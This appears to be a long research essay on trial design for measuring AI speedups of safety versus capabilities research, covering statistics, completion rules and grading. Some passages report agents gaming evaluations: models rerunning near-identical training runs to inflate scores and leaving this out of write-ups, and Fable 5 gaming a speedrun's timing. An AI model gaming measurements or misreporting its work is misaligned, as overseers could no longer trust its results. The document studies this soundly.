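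For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas, which Chen and colleagues then carried out. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On three of them, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. On the other four, the agents overtook the best human idea after 8.6 hours on average. At about $4 an hour for each agent, that is roughly $170 in model fees, little more than the $150 that a researcher received for one hour. (Training the small models cost extra.)

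The comparison favored the agents, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as fair. The researchers contributed only about four ideas per failure and never saw how they performed, while the agents tried about 150 methods and learned from each. If the human and AI methods had come from the same normal distribution, the best of 150 would still be expected to beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations. Some of this advantage is real, because searching longer finds better methods, and some is luck in the scoring.

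Thirty runs that began with one of the researchers' ideas did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that the researchers' ideas were not what limited progress on these problems. It is weaker evidence on whether human ideas matter at all, since both sets of agents began by reading the published literature, most of which was written by people.

### Safety problems without a score

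Chen and colleagues picked these failures partly because public benchmarks for them already existed. They contrast these failures with problems such as *scalable oversight* (supervising AI on work that people can't easily judge) and getting a model to reveal what it knows. On such problems, a mistaken result may look just like a correct one.

The agents' work was meant to advance safety research, but the daily tasks closely resembled ML engineering. The agents trained a model, checked its score and tried again. Their success is good evidence that AI can help substantially with safety research. But we can infer little from it about interpretability, where researchers have no benchmark for checking whether an explanation is right.

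The experiment by Chen and colleagues provides even less evidence about evaluation work, because the researchers chose the failures, collected the benchmarks and validated them before the agents began. If a deception benchmark actually measured how often a model sounds unsure, 48 hours of optimization would produce a hesitant model with a high score. Testing on unseen benchmarks guards against this if those benchmarks are valid. When METR asked AI models to design an evaluation themselves, its researchers considered none of the designs useful.

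Safety researchers could narrow the gap by turning more of their problems into ones where solutions can be scored. The January forecaster recommends doing this, for example by building models that misbehave in known ways so that others can test methods for catching them. AI would then help more with safety research even if the models did not improve. However, researchers might drift towards problems that are easy to score and neglect those that matter more.

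### Agents on open-ended capabilities research

Capabilities research has problems of this sort too. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether a model can discover a new machine-learning technique. The task was to invent a post-training method (a way of training a model further after its initial training) that would beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a strong, recently published method. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

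GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and neither had seen the paper. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods. The figure was 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training and excluding the parts that broke the task's limits. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they knew this was misleading, but Sol's write-up left out the repeats and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully. So even a task with a numerical score can need a lot of checking, which weakens the forecaster's assumption that feedback in capabilities research is reliable and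 easy to get.

Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still fell short of its results, and so did Fable 5 when given the full text. The models therefore had difficulty with more than coming up with the idea.

Chen and colleagues' agents and the InnovationEval agents did similar work, designing post-training methods and testing them against a score. Their results don't show that AI is better at safety research, because the safety agents had to beat untrained small models and untested ideas, while the capabilities agents had to beat a strong baseline and match a method already known to work. The results might have looked quite different if those comparisons had been swapped.

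Agents do better on capabilities tasks that reward many small improvements. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models on a variant of the NanoGPT speedrun, the competition on which METR based its Budget NanoGPT Speedrun task. Fable 5, which had failed to improve on the InnovationEval baseline, closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record. InnovationEval and the speedrun are both scored capabilities research tasks, so a comparison of safety and capabilities research could give very different results depending on which of them it used.

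*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a test that separates engineering from the rest of research. Agents received the central question of an unpublished machine-learning paper, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing power, and that paper's authors graded the output. On the two papers tested, a very small sample, the agents completed all the engineering without help but could not make substantial progress on the research question.

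METR noticed something similar in June 2026, when it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize (METR, 2026).

METR has since given several models both an engineering task and a conceptual one. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which tests conceptual reasoning with rated arguments. METR also gave Mythos 5.1 these two tasks, plus one in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. Mythos 5.2 improved on tasks that are easy to check, but METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. According to Anthropic's *System Card*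 (2026), Opus 5.5 is also far from being able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers.

This pairing of tasks is a sensible start, but it can't show whether AI helps more with safety research or with ML engineering. One task yields a training time and the other a score for reasoning about arguments, and the two can't be compared directly. Judging arguments is also only a small part of safety research.

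### Why an agent's score differs from a person's speedup

An agent can fail at a task and still save a researcher most of the work. Suppose an agent working alone makes little progress on a research question but does all the engineering for the paper correctly. If engineering takes 60% of the hours, the researchers only have to do the other 40%, so they finish up to 2.5 times as fast.

The reverse also happens, because a person has to find out whether the agent succeeded. Take a task that needs h hours by hand. An agent tries it first and succeeds with probability p, the person spends c hours checking the result, and if the agent has failed, the person does the task by hand. If the check always gives the right verdict, then on average:

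speedup = h ÷ (c + (1 − p) × h)

Suppose that an engineering task and an interpretability task each take 10 hours by hand, and that the agent succeeds at both 80% of the time. Redoing the failed tasks by hand adds an average of 2 hours per task. The engineer checks the result in half an hour by running the script, so the speedup is 10/(0.5 + 2) = 4. The interpretability researcher needs five hours of further experiments to check the explanation, so the speedup is 10/(5 + 2), or about 1.4. The agent would score the same on a benchmark of either task, but the engineer's speedup would be almost three times as large.

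The formula leaves out several effects of people working with agents. A failed attempt may contain useful code, and a person can often rescue an agent by correcting one bad decision early on. A person may also accept a wrong result, which makes the work look faster than it was. These effects probably differ between kinds of research, and a test of the agent alone can't measure them.

### Tracking safety and capabilities separately

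In March 2026, Chan and colleagues recommended that AI companies separately track how far they have automated safety research and capabilities research. The researchers consider staff surveys and evaluations of AI systems more straightforward for this than randomized trials.

Inexpensive measures such as benchmarks and self-reports would be more useful together than alone. If agents did equally well on safety and engineering tasks but only the engineers reported large gains, checking the output might take longer in safety research, or the engineers might be overestimating their gains. A company could then run a trial on just those tasks instead of covering everything its researchers do. Chan and colleagues point out that current benchmarks mostly test software engineering and neglect parts of research such as choosing which ideas to pursue, so they are a weak basis for this comparison.

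Chan and colleagues also propose counting researchers and recording how they spend their time. Both matter because equal speedups needn't lead to equal progress. Suppose that AI doubles the speed of 20 safety researchers and 80 capabilities researchers, and the company then moves 10 people from safety to capabilities. A trial would correctly find a ratio of speedups of 1, but safety research would proceed at the same rate as before AI, while capabilities research would go 2.25 times as fast.

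## Deciding when an open-ended research task is complete

Anyone who times open-ended research has to choose what counts as the end. A research question can end in a finding, a null result, a different question or the researcher giving up. Often only the researcher can judge when that has happened, whereas a bug fix is finished when a colleague merges it into the shared code. AI may change when researchers think they are done.

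Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model agrees with wrong sums, and needs 20 hours by hand to find an explanation she trusts. With AI, she stops after 6 hours with a plausible explanation. The recorded speedup is 3.3, but she has checked less. Or suppose AI makes each check so quick that she runs thirty more and stops after 25 hours. The recorded speedup is then 0.8, although her explanation is much sounder. Neither figure measures how much faster she would reach the same standard of evidence with AI.

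### Possible endpoints

Letting participants say when they have finished is easy and works for any research question, but it causes this problem. Asking them how confident they are when they stop helps only a little, because AI may change their confidence too.

A score threshold, like the target run time in METR's pilot, determines when a task is complete, so the participant doesn't decide. But a threshold covers only what the score measures, and most research questions have no score.

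Organisers can also divide a task into milestones, such as reproducing a behaviour, finding a component that affects it and predicting what happens without that component, so that people who never finish still provide some information. Hong and colleagues set a milestone for each task in their laboratory trial, but found that these came too late to separate people who had made good early progress from those who had made almost none. Milestones also assume that everyone takes the same route. A researcher who guesses the answer early may skip two of them, and AI may speed people through the first stages, which are mostly coding, without getting them any closer to the answer.

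With a fixed time budget, nobody has to decide when to stop. Everyone works for 40 hours, and then graders who don't know which arm each person was in judge the results. This measures quality, but a grade of 7 instead of 5 can't be converted into a speedup. To estimate one, organisers could save everyone's work after 10, 20, 30 and 40 hours, have each version graded, and find out when the AI arm reached the other arm's final grade. With 20 people and two graders for each version, that takes 160 gradings instead of 40.

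An independent panel could decide whether a result is good enough to accept, as reviewers do with a pull request. This is the closest to how research normally ends, but the trial's usefulness would depend heavily on how strict the panel is. According to Newsroom America, METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. If a panel were that strict with the participants in a trial, nobody in either arm would finish, and the trial would provide no evidence about speed. The panel should also answer only yes or no, because someone who submits after 10 hours, receives a list of faults and submits again after 15 has had the panel's help.

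The best endpoint for measuring speed is probably a threshold that the organisers check on material the participants haven't seen, if they can build one. Blinded grading is a useful second outcome because it can show whether participants reached the threshold with worse work.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing a single main outcome before the trial and, if it has to change, reporting results for both the original and the revised outcome. Sometimes a change is reasonable. After their study had ended, Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure because they had given participants only small volumes of DNA. They did this before they knew who was in which arm, so they could not have picked a figure that favoured one arm.

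### A completion rule for each kind of work

An ML engineering task can end when a script reaches a target run time. Suppose a fine-tuning script takes 60 minutes. The task is complete when a new version has a median run time of 30 minutes or less over five runs on the organisers' machine, and the model it trains does as well as the original model on a hidden test. The measured time must include all the preparation the script does.

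*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* shows why the details matter. The research group Fulcrum asked AI models to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible. Fable 5 beat the previous record by 22.0% in measurements taken during the runs. After the researchers removed the changes that only gamed the measurement and timed the best solution 200 times, the improvement was 7.6%. Part of the drop may be due to chance, because they had timed each version only 4 to 16 times during the runs. Fable had prepared data before the timing began, resubmitted nearly identical code to try to get a faster machine, and paused for 60 seconds to let the chip cool down. A person working with such a model could submit a script like this in good faith.

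Fable often turned to these tricks after finishing what it treated as the real work, when instructions in the software required it to keep improving its score until the budget ran out. Letting people stop at a target removes some of this pressure, although someone two minutes short of it may still be tempted.

A participant who concludes that the 30-minute target is impossible has not completed this task, so the organisers need to reach the target themselves before the trial to make sure it is possible.

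An interpretability task can end when someone can use the participant's explanation to predict the effects of interventions the participant has not seen. For the model that agrees with wrong sums, an intervention might switch off two components at once. The organisers prepare 100 interventions, half of which change the model's answer. The participant submits a written explanation of limited length, and someone without access to the model uses it to predict the result of each one. The task is complete when at least 80 predictions are correct.

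The balance between the two halves is important because if only 20 of the 100 interventions changed the answer, an "explanation" that nothing ever matters would score 80%. There must also be enough interventions, because AI can easily produce many explanations. With only 20 interventions, random guesses would reach 80% about 0.6% of the time, so an agent that submitted 100 worthless explanations would have a 45% chance of passing at least once. With 100 interventions, random guesses would almost never reach 80%, but the organisers should still limit submissions and use new interventions for each one.

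An agent could also pass by switching off every component in turn and listing the effects, without understanding anything. Limiting the explanation's length and testing it on pairs of components makes this harder, because a model with 500 components has 124,750 pairs, and the effect of switching off two components together is often not the sum of their separate effects. But some explanations that pass may be little more than compressed tables of results, and a blinded grader should look for these.

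A null result also completes the task if it supports predictions. Examples include finding that the component everyone suspects is not responsible, or that many components contribute and no single one matters much. The task remains unfinished if the researcher can report only that a week of searching found nothing, because that supports no predictions.

An evaluation task can end when the participant's test identifies which models have a planted behaviour. For example, the organisers could train some small models to conceal their mistakes and leave others honest. The participant can practise on a few labelled models before the test is run on 20 unlabelled ones. The task is complete when the test classifies at least 18 correctly, which coin flips would achieve about once in 5,000 attempts.

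The easiest way to pass without good research is to detect traces of the extra training instead of the concealment it planted. For example, if that training made the dishonest models write shorter answers, a test that counts words would classify them perfectly. To prevent this, the organisers can give the honest models just as much extra training on harmless material, plant the concealment in several ways, and leave some of those ways out of the practice set. Some of the honest models should also make many mistakes and admit them, so that a test that only measures competence fails. Even then, passing shows only that the test detects planted concealment, and concealment that arises in ordinary training may look different.

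In evaluation work, a null result usually means that a test found no sign of the behaviour in an ordinary model. The result is informative only if the same test has detected the behaviour where it was known to exist. A participant can therefore report a null result, but the task is complete only when the test has also passed on the 20 models.

Under the rules for interpretability and evaluation, the organisers choose the question, build the models and decide what counts as evidence, which is much of the research. They also give participants a score, which researchers in these fields usually lack, and agents are good at improving scores. AI will therefore probably speed up these tasks more than it speeds up ordinary interpretability and evaluation work.

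### Unfinished tasks and restricted mean time

Some participants will not meet the completion rule before the trial ends, however good the rule is. Suppose ten people work with AI and ten without, with a limit of 40 hours. Eight of those with AI finish, taking an average of 20 hours, and five of those without AI finish, taking an average of 24.

| Calculation | Hours with AI | Hours without AI | Speedup |
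|---|---|---|---|
| Average of those who finished | 20 | 24 | 1.20 |
| Average of everyone, counting up to 40 hours | 24 | 32 | 1.33 |
| Typical time in a model that allows for censoring | 22 | 40 | 1.8 |

Comparing only those who finished gives a speedup of 24/20 = 1.2. This leaves out five people without AI and only two with it, so it hides part of the benefit. Counting each unfinished task as 40 hours gives an average of (8 × 20 + 2 × 40)/10 = 24 hours with AI and (5 × 24 + 5 × 40)/10 = 32 hours without it, a speedup of 32/24 = 1.33. (With so few people, all of this is uncertain. Chance could easily explain why eight finished in one arm and five in the other.)

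Those averages are *restricted mean times*. If T is the time a person needs and τ is the limit, then:

restricted mean time = average of min(T, τ)

*Restricted mean survival time* (Royston and Parmar, 2013) describes this measure as a possible basis for medical trials, where T is often the time until death. The measure equals the area, up to the time limit, under a curve that shows the share of people who have not yet reached the event at each moment.

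The curve is useful when someone leaves early. Suppose four people start a task. One finishes after 10 hours, one leaves the trial after 15 because of a family emergency, and the others finish after 20 and 30. The *Kaplan–Meier* method recalculates the unfinished share at each completion, using only the people still under observation. The share falls to 3/4 after 10 hours. At 20 hours, one of the two people still working finishes, so it falls to 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, and at 30 hours it reaches zero. The area under the curve is 10 × 1 + 10 × 3/4 + 10 × 3/8 = 21.25 hours. Leaving out the person who left would give 20 hours, and treating her 15 hours as a completion would give 18.75. The method assumes that people who leave would have done about as well as those who stay, which is plausible if they leave for a family emergency but not if they leave because they are stuck.

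A ratio of restricted means depends on the time limit. If everyone who finished in the main example had taken 30 hours or less, a 30-hour limit would have given averages of 22 and 27 hours, a speedup of 1.23. The organisers therefore need to set the limit in advance and report it with the result.

*Time-to-event models* use unfinished tasks in a different way. The best known, the Cox model, compares the arms' hazards, which here are the rates at which people who are still working finish. It assumes that the ratio between these hazards stays constant, but the ratio could change during a task if AI helps a lot with setting up an experiment and very little with interpreting it. *Statistical Issues and Lessons Learned From COVID-19 Clinical Trials* says the ratio is not interpretable when it changes over time. *Estimation of combined treatment effects by restricted mean survival time* reports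 that medical researchers increasingly use restricted means, partly because of concern about this assumption. Even a constant hazard ratio can differ from the speedup. For example, if the hazard grows in proportion to the hours already worked, doubling everyone's speed gives a hazard ratio of 4.

An *accelerated failure time* model suits productivity trials better, because it estimates the speedup directly. It extends the regression from METR's first trial, in which the logarithm of the time depends on whether AI was allowed, to include unfinished tasks. The model uses the probability of the actual time for a finished task, and the probability of needing more than 40 hours for an unfinished one. If the log times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7, typical times of 22 hours with AI and 40 without, a speedup of 1.8, fit the invented results closely.

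The restricted mean gives a lower figure because it counts every unfinished task as 40 hours, even if it would have taken 100. But the model's figure of 1.8 depends on the assumed shape of the bell curve beyond 40 hours, where there are no observations. If the two people with AI who didn't finish were pursuing a wrong explanation and would have needed months to notice, 1.8 is too high. The restricted mean is the safer main result, with the model as a second analysis. The two figures will usually be closer if the time limit is long enough for nearly everyone to finish.

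Leaving out unfinished attempts is a problem in existing data. METR measures AI models by the length of task they can complete, called their time horizon, and bases a task's length on how long people take to do it. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that these people could drop tasks when they were making no progress, most had to stop after about eight hours, and METR averaged only the successful attempts. A task that takes people between 1 and 10 hours could then appear about as long as one that takes between 1 and 100 hours.

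METR (2026) explains that it left out the failures because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. That is a fair reason not to treat every failure as a sign of a long task, but some of the failures probably were. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised the estimated horizons by 28% to 47%. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10%, probably because the error was similar for old and new models. In a productivity trial, the error would cancel out only if people in both arms gave up equally often and for the same reasons, which is unlikely if AI affects when people give up.

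### When someone abandons or changes the question

Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients stop taking a drug or switch to another. Their standard guideline is E9(R1), the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), from ICH, an international body that harmonises drug regulation. ICH calls these *intercurrent events*, meaning events after treatment starts that affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. ICH says researchers should decide how to handle them when they define the estimand, before they design the trial.

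The FDA, the US drug regulator, publishes the same guideline, which sets out five strategies. Applied to a research task, they are:

- **Treatment policy:** ignore the event and use the actual completion time.
- **Hypothetical:** estimate how long the task would have taken if the event had not happened.
- **Composite variable:** make the event part of the outcome, for example by counting an abandoned task as a failure.
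- **While on treatment:** use only what happened before the event.
- **Principal stratum:** estimate the effect only for people who would have had the event, or avoided it, in certain arms.

Which strategy is right depends on the event, and a trial can use several. A reasonable plan for the 40-hour trial would be:

| Event | Strategy | What the analyst records |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in the AI arm stops using AI | Treatment policy | Her actual completion time |
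| Someone switches to a new model released during the trial | Hypothetical | Her hours before the switch, as a lower limit |
| Someone gives up because she is stuck | Composite variable | 40 hours, unfinished |
| Someone adjusts the question within limits set in advance | Treatment policy | Her actual time to meet the original rule |
| Someone moves to a different question | Composite variable | 40 hours, unfinished, with a separate grade for the new work |

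ICH treats leaving the trial altogether as missing data, not as an intercurrent event, although a person may have had an intercurrent event before leaving. The same applies when the trial ends before someone finishes. A restricted mean up to 40 hours avoids this second problem because it doesn't depend on what happens after 40 hours.

How the analyst counts people who give up can change the result considerably. Suppose that two of the five people without AI who did not finish gave up after 12 hours. If the analyst counts 12 hours as their time, the average without AI falls from 32 hours to 26.4 and the speedup falls from 1.33 to 1.1. AI would look less useful because people without it had given up sooner.

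One objection to recording 40 hours is that it penalises a researcher for dropping a hopeless question after 12 hours, which is good research. The objection is strong when she can show why the question is hopeless. The completion rule should then accept her negative finding, as the interpretability rule does, and record her time as 12 hours. Without such evidence, nobody can tell whether she stopped out of good judgement or impatience.

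Completion is harder to judge when a researcher changes her question, because finding a better question is valuable. If the trial accepts any question she ends up with, its estimand includes task substitution, and AI may look fast because it steers people towards easier questions. Holding her to the original question keeps the comparison fair but misses some of the value of her work. The plan therefore grades the new work separately. A judge who doesn't know which arm she is in should decide whether she has adjusted the question or replaced it.

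The principal stratum strategy doesn't justify comparing only the people who finished. It applies to people who would finish both with and without AI, and nobody can identify them because each person works in only one arm. In the example, the eight who finished with AI may include five who would have finished anyway, averaging 16 hours with AI, and three slower people who finished only because of AI, averaging about 27. The average for all eight is 20 hours, which gives a speedup of 24/20 = 1.2, but the speedup for the first five would be 24/16 = 1.5.

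Hong and colleagues followed this guideline in their laboratory trial. To compare how many people completed the tasks, they kept everyone in the analysis, including those who stopped attending. To compare times, they treated those who stopped attending as censored. They also analysed the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In that group, 80% of those with AI succeeded in growing cells, compared with 63% of those without (p = 0.025). The same comparison among all participants gave p = 0.059. A researcher free to choose between these analyses afterwards could have reported either a significant or a non-significant result. Hong and colleagues had specified the analysis of all participants as the main one.

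### Agreement between graders

Even with numerical rules, people have to judge whether a faster script is legitimate or an explanation is more than a table of results. Kelly and colleagues recommend measuring how well graders agree, setting a minimum level of agreement in advance, training graders together on sample work, and checking whether their standards change over time. Nobody has tested whether trials that follow their 33 guidelines produce better evidence, but these steps cost little compared with paying people to do 40 hours of research.

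The percentage of cases in which graders agree can be misleading. Suppose two graders each pass 160 of 200 reports and give the same verdict on 170, or 85%. If they had passed 80% at random, they would still have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of reports. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining agreement they achieved:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.53

For numerical grades, the usual measure is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between pieces of work. Kelly and colleagues give 0.70 as an example of a minimum. If the figure for a single grader is 0.5, half of the variation is noise, and the trial needs about twice as many participants to detect the same difference in quality. Averaging several graders helps. With k graders and a single-grader figure of r, the reliability of the average is:

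k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the scores of any two graders correlate at r = 0.5, the average of three graders' scores has a reliability of (3 × 0.5)/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75. For long projects, adding two graders will usually cost much less than doubling the number of participants.

The three graders can agree closely and still be wrong. If they are all impressed by fluent writing, they will all overrate reports that AI has polished.

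### Hiding signs of AI use

Graders who know that a report comes from the AI arm may score it too low or too high. Kelly and colleagues recommend removing identifying data, showing the work in random order, and using graders who have no other role in the trial. Hong and colleagues went further. Participants submitted samples under code names, two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected them, and the staff received batches that mixed samples from both arms.

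Research reports are harder to disguise than cell samples, because the style of the text and code can reveal AI use. The organisers could ask all participants to report the claim, the evidence, the checks and the known weaknesses on the same short form. The organisers could also run the code themselves and show graders only its output. An editor or an AI model could then rewrite all the reports in one style, but this may correct mistakes or introduce new ones, so participants should approve the new version before anyone grades it. Rewriting also removes any benefit AI brings to the writing, which is appropriate if the estimand concerns the quality of the research, but not if it includes how clearly people report it.

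The organisers can check whether the disguise worked by asking graders to guess which arm each report came from. If AI was used for half of 40 reports, a grader guessing at random would get 30 or more right only about once in 900 attempts. A grader who does that well may have seen through the disguise, but she may also have guessed correctly because the AI-assisted work was better and she expected it to be. Asking for the reason behind each guess helps to separate these explanations. If she says "the comments read like a chatbot's", the disguise failed, but if she says "the checks were unusually thorough", she may be responding to the effect that the trial is meant to measure.

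## Comparing speedups between kinds of research in one trial

Once organisers have a rule for when an interpretability task is complete, they can time it with and without AI, just as they would an engineering task. They could measure the speedup for each kind of task in a separate trial, but a gap between the results might come from different participants, AI models or time limits. A single trial can hold most of these constant. However, it needs many more tasks than a trial that measures only an average speedup. Organisers also can't randomly assign the kind of work, because it is a fixed property of each task.

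### Randomizing within each category

In *stratified randomization*, organisers sort tasks into categories, or *strata*, and then randomize separately within each one. The trial of AI feedback on preprints randomized separately within each of 150 fields. To compare kinds of research, organisers should also randomize separately for each researcher, so that one person's interpretability tasks form one stratum and their engineering tasks form another.

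Suppose eight researchers each list four engineering tasks and four interpretability tasks. From each list of four, a computer picks two at random for the AI arm, so everyone does two tasks of each kind with AI and two without. If the organisers flipped a coin for every task instead, a researcher's four interpretability tasks would all land in the same arm one time in eight, and that person's interpretability work with AI couldn't be compared with their interpretability work without it. The chance of this happening to at least one of the eight researchers is about 66%.

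Becker and colleagues tried something similar for 25 early tasks in METR's first trial, but stopped because developers' lists were too short. Coin flips then contributed to an uneven split of 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. An imbalance of that size reduces precision by only about 1% across a whole trial, but a three-to-one split in a stratum of four tasks raises the variance by a third.

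Fixing the number of tasks in each arm makes assignments easier to predict. For example, if each researcher does two tasks with AI, one who submits tasks one at a time and has already done both knows that the next will be without AI and may submit an easy one. The organisers should therefore collect each researcher's full list of tasks before assigning any.

### The ratio of speedups

An analyst can extend the regression from METR's first trial to several kinds of work:

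log T = researcher effect + δ·log F + category effect + β·AI + noise

As before, T is the completion time and the forecast F is a proxy for the task's difficulty, but β now has a separate value for each category. The researcher effect accounts for some people being faster than others. The category effect accounts for differences between categories that exist with or without AI, such as interpretability tasks overrunning their forecasts more often than engineering tasks.

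Call the AI effects β_E for engineering and β_I for interpretability. The speedup in each category is e^(−β), so:

ratio of speedups = e^(−β_E) ÷ e^(−β_I) = e^(β_I − β_E)

If β_E is −0.69 and β_I is −0.29, the speedups are 2 and 1.33, so the engineering speedup is 1.5 times as large. Becker and colleagues used a model of this form to compare subgroups, such as developers with and without experience of Cursor.

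The ratio and the hours saved can rank two fields in opposite orders. Suppose AI cuts an engineering task from 4 hours to 2 and an interpretability task from 20 hours to 15. It saves more hours on the interpretability task (5 against 2), but only because that task is longer. On work that would take 40 hours unaided, AI would save 20 hours in engineering and 10 in interpretability. If AI doubled the speed of both tasks, it would save 2 hours on the engineering task and 10 on the interpretability task, even though the speedups would be equal. Hours saved are the right measure for a manager with a fixed list of jobs, but the ratio is better for judging which field AI accelerates more.

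Researchers should publish the speedup for each kind of research alongside the ratio. A ratio of 1.5 could come from speedups of 3 and 2, or from 0.9 and 0.6, where AI slows down both kinds.

### How many tasks the comparison needs

METR's first trial gives a rough estimate of the noise, the scatter in log times that the forecasts don't explain. Its 95% interval of +2% to +39% runs from 0.02 to 0.33 on the log scale and spans 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error was about 0.079. For N tasks in two equal arms with noise σ, the standard error of the overall AI effect is 2σ/√N. With 246 tasks, σ is 0.079 × √246 ÷ 2, or about 0.62.

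Now split the same N tasks equally between two categories. Each category has half as many tasks, which raises the standard error of its AI effect by a factor of √2. Taking the difference between two such effects raises it by √2 again:

standard error of the difference = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the difference in speedup between the two kinds of research is twice that of the overall effect, so measuring the difference as precisely as the overall effect takes four times as many tasks.

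*Power* is the chance that a trial finds a statistically significant effect when a real effect of a given size exists. The statistician Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains that for 80% power, the true effect must be 2.8 standard errors from zero. For a ratio of speedups R, this gives:

N = (2.8 × 4σ ÷ log R)²

| Ratio of speedups | Tasks if σ = 0.62 | Tasks if σ = 0.82 | Tasks if σ = 1 |
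|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 180 | 260 |
| 1.5 | 290 | 510 | 760 |
| 1.25 | 970 | 1,700 | 2,500 |
| 1.1 | 5,300 | 9,300 | 14,000 |

The middle column is a guess based on METR's repeat trial. If the two intervals METR published for it are 95% intervals and come from about 800 tasks, the noise was roughly 0.82. The developers and projects were more varied than in the first trial, as they would be in a trial that covers several kinds of research. A trial the size of METR's could therefore detect a ratio of 1.5, but detecting 1.25 would probably take more tasks than either METR trial had.

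These totals also assume that the tasks are split evenly between the two categories. If only a fifth were interpretability tasks, detecting a ratio of 1.5 would take about 460 tasks instead of 290.

Gelman's figure of 16 applies when the difference between two effects is half as large as their average. Suppose AI makes engineering 1.66 times as fast and interpretability 1.36 times as fast, so the geometric mean is 1.5 and the ratio is 1.22. With σ at 0.62, about 73 tasks are enough to detect the average speedup, but detecting the ratio takes about 1,170. The factor is smaller when the difference is larger relative to the average. If the speedups were 2.25 and 1, the average would still be 1.5, but 73 tasks would be enough to detect either the average or the ratio.

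A trial that is too small can also produce an exaggerated difference. With 73 tasks and a true ratio of 1.22, the chance of a significant difference is about 10%. In Gelman's simulation of this situation, the significant estimates averaged 2.4 standard errors, while the true value was 0.7 standard errors. Here that would mean a published ratio of about 2.

Researchers often avoid this arithmetic by testing each category separately. Suppose a trial has 80 tasks of each kind and finds a speedup of 1.5 for engineering (interval 1.14 to 1.97) and 1.25 for interpretability (0.95 to 1.64). The ratio of the two speedups is 1.2, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.76, so they may well be equal. It would be a mistake to conclude that AI helps only with engineering because only the engineering result is significant. The research-methods blog Data Colada lists this mistake among the reasons so many small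 studies seem to find differences between groups.

### Longer tasks and repeated measurements

The noise figure of 0.62 comes from tasks that took two hours on average. A week-long research task could be less noisy if it consists of many small jobs, because lucky and unlucky ones partly cancel out, or much noisier if most of the time depends on whether the researcher pursues the right explanation first. Interpretability tasks are probably more often of the second kind, and a noise level of 1 would raise the number of tasks required for a ratio of 1.5 from 290 to 760. Longer tasks are also more expensive and more likely to be unfinished when the trial stops, which leaves less information per task.

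The noise may differ between the categories too. If it were 0.5 for engineering and 1 for interpretability, the organisers would do best to include twice as many interpretability tasks as engineering tasks. The comparison would then be about as precise as one with 11% more tasks split equally.

Taking several measurements from each researcher removes differences in general speed, which can be large. ErnestScribbler found that an error the size of the spread between people would move METR's time horizons by a factor of 2.3. But repeated measurements don't make up for having few researchers, because people also differ in how much AI helps them, and twenty tasks from one person still show how only one person uses AI. The formula above ignores this variation, so it is accurate enough for the people in the trial but too optimistic for researchers in general.

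Fixed tasks raise the same problem. METR's pilot had one engineering task, and adding one interpretability task would not make it a comparison of fields, however many people attempted both. If the log speedup varies between tasks within each field with a standard deviation of 0.4, two tasks could easily differ in speedup by a factor of up to 3 even if AI helped both fields equally. With 20 tasks from each field, the fields' average speedups could easily differ by a factor of up to about 1.3. When participants bring their own tasks, almost every task is different, so the noise already includes most of this variation.

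### Differences that come from the mix of steps

AI can speed up engineering more than interpretability even if it helps equally with coding in both, because coding can take up a larger share of the hours in engineering. Suppose coding takes 70% of the hours in engineering and 30% in interpretability, and AI makes coding three times as fast in both fields but changes nothing else. Engineering would then be about 1.9 times as fast overall, and interpretability 1.25 times as fast.

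| A task that takes 10 hours without AI | Coding | Everything else | Total with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 7 hours, cut to 2.33 | 3 hours | 5.33 hours | 1.88 |
| Interpretability | 3 hours, cut to 1 | 7 hours | 8 hours | 1.25 |

The ratio of speedups is 1.5, even though AI helps equally with every step. This ratio is correct for whole tasks and is the relevant figure for comparing how fast the fields move today, but it doesn't imply that AI is bad at interpretability.

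The distinction matters for forecasts. If a later model did the coding instantly but still didn't help with the other steps, the speedups would be 3.33 and 1.43, and the ratio would rise to 2.33. If it instead tripled the speed of every step, both speedups would be 3 and the ratio would fall to 1.

To separate the two explanations, organisers need to know how long each step takes without AI. They could then estimate a speedup for each step in each field and calculate what the ratio would be if both fields had the same mix of steps. In the example, people who use AI spend only 44% of their engineering time and 12.5% of their interpretability time on coding. If organisers took those shares from a current time-tracking study and treated them as shares of unaided work, they would calculate speedups of 1.41 and 1.09, a ratio of 1.29 instead of 1.5. Cunningham and Whitfill define this difference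 as the one between old-task and new-task weights.

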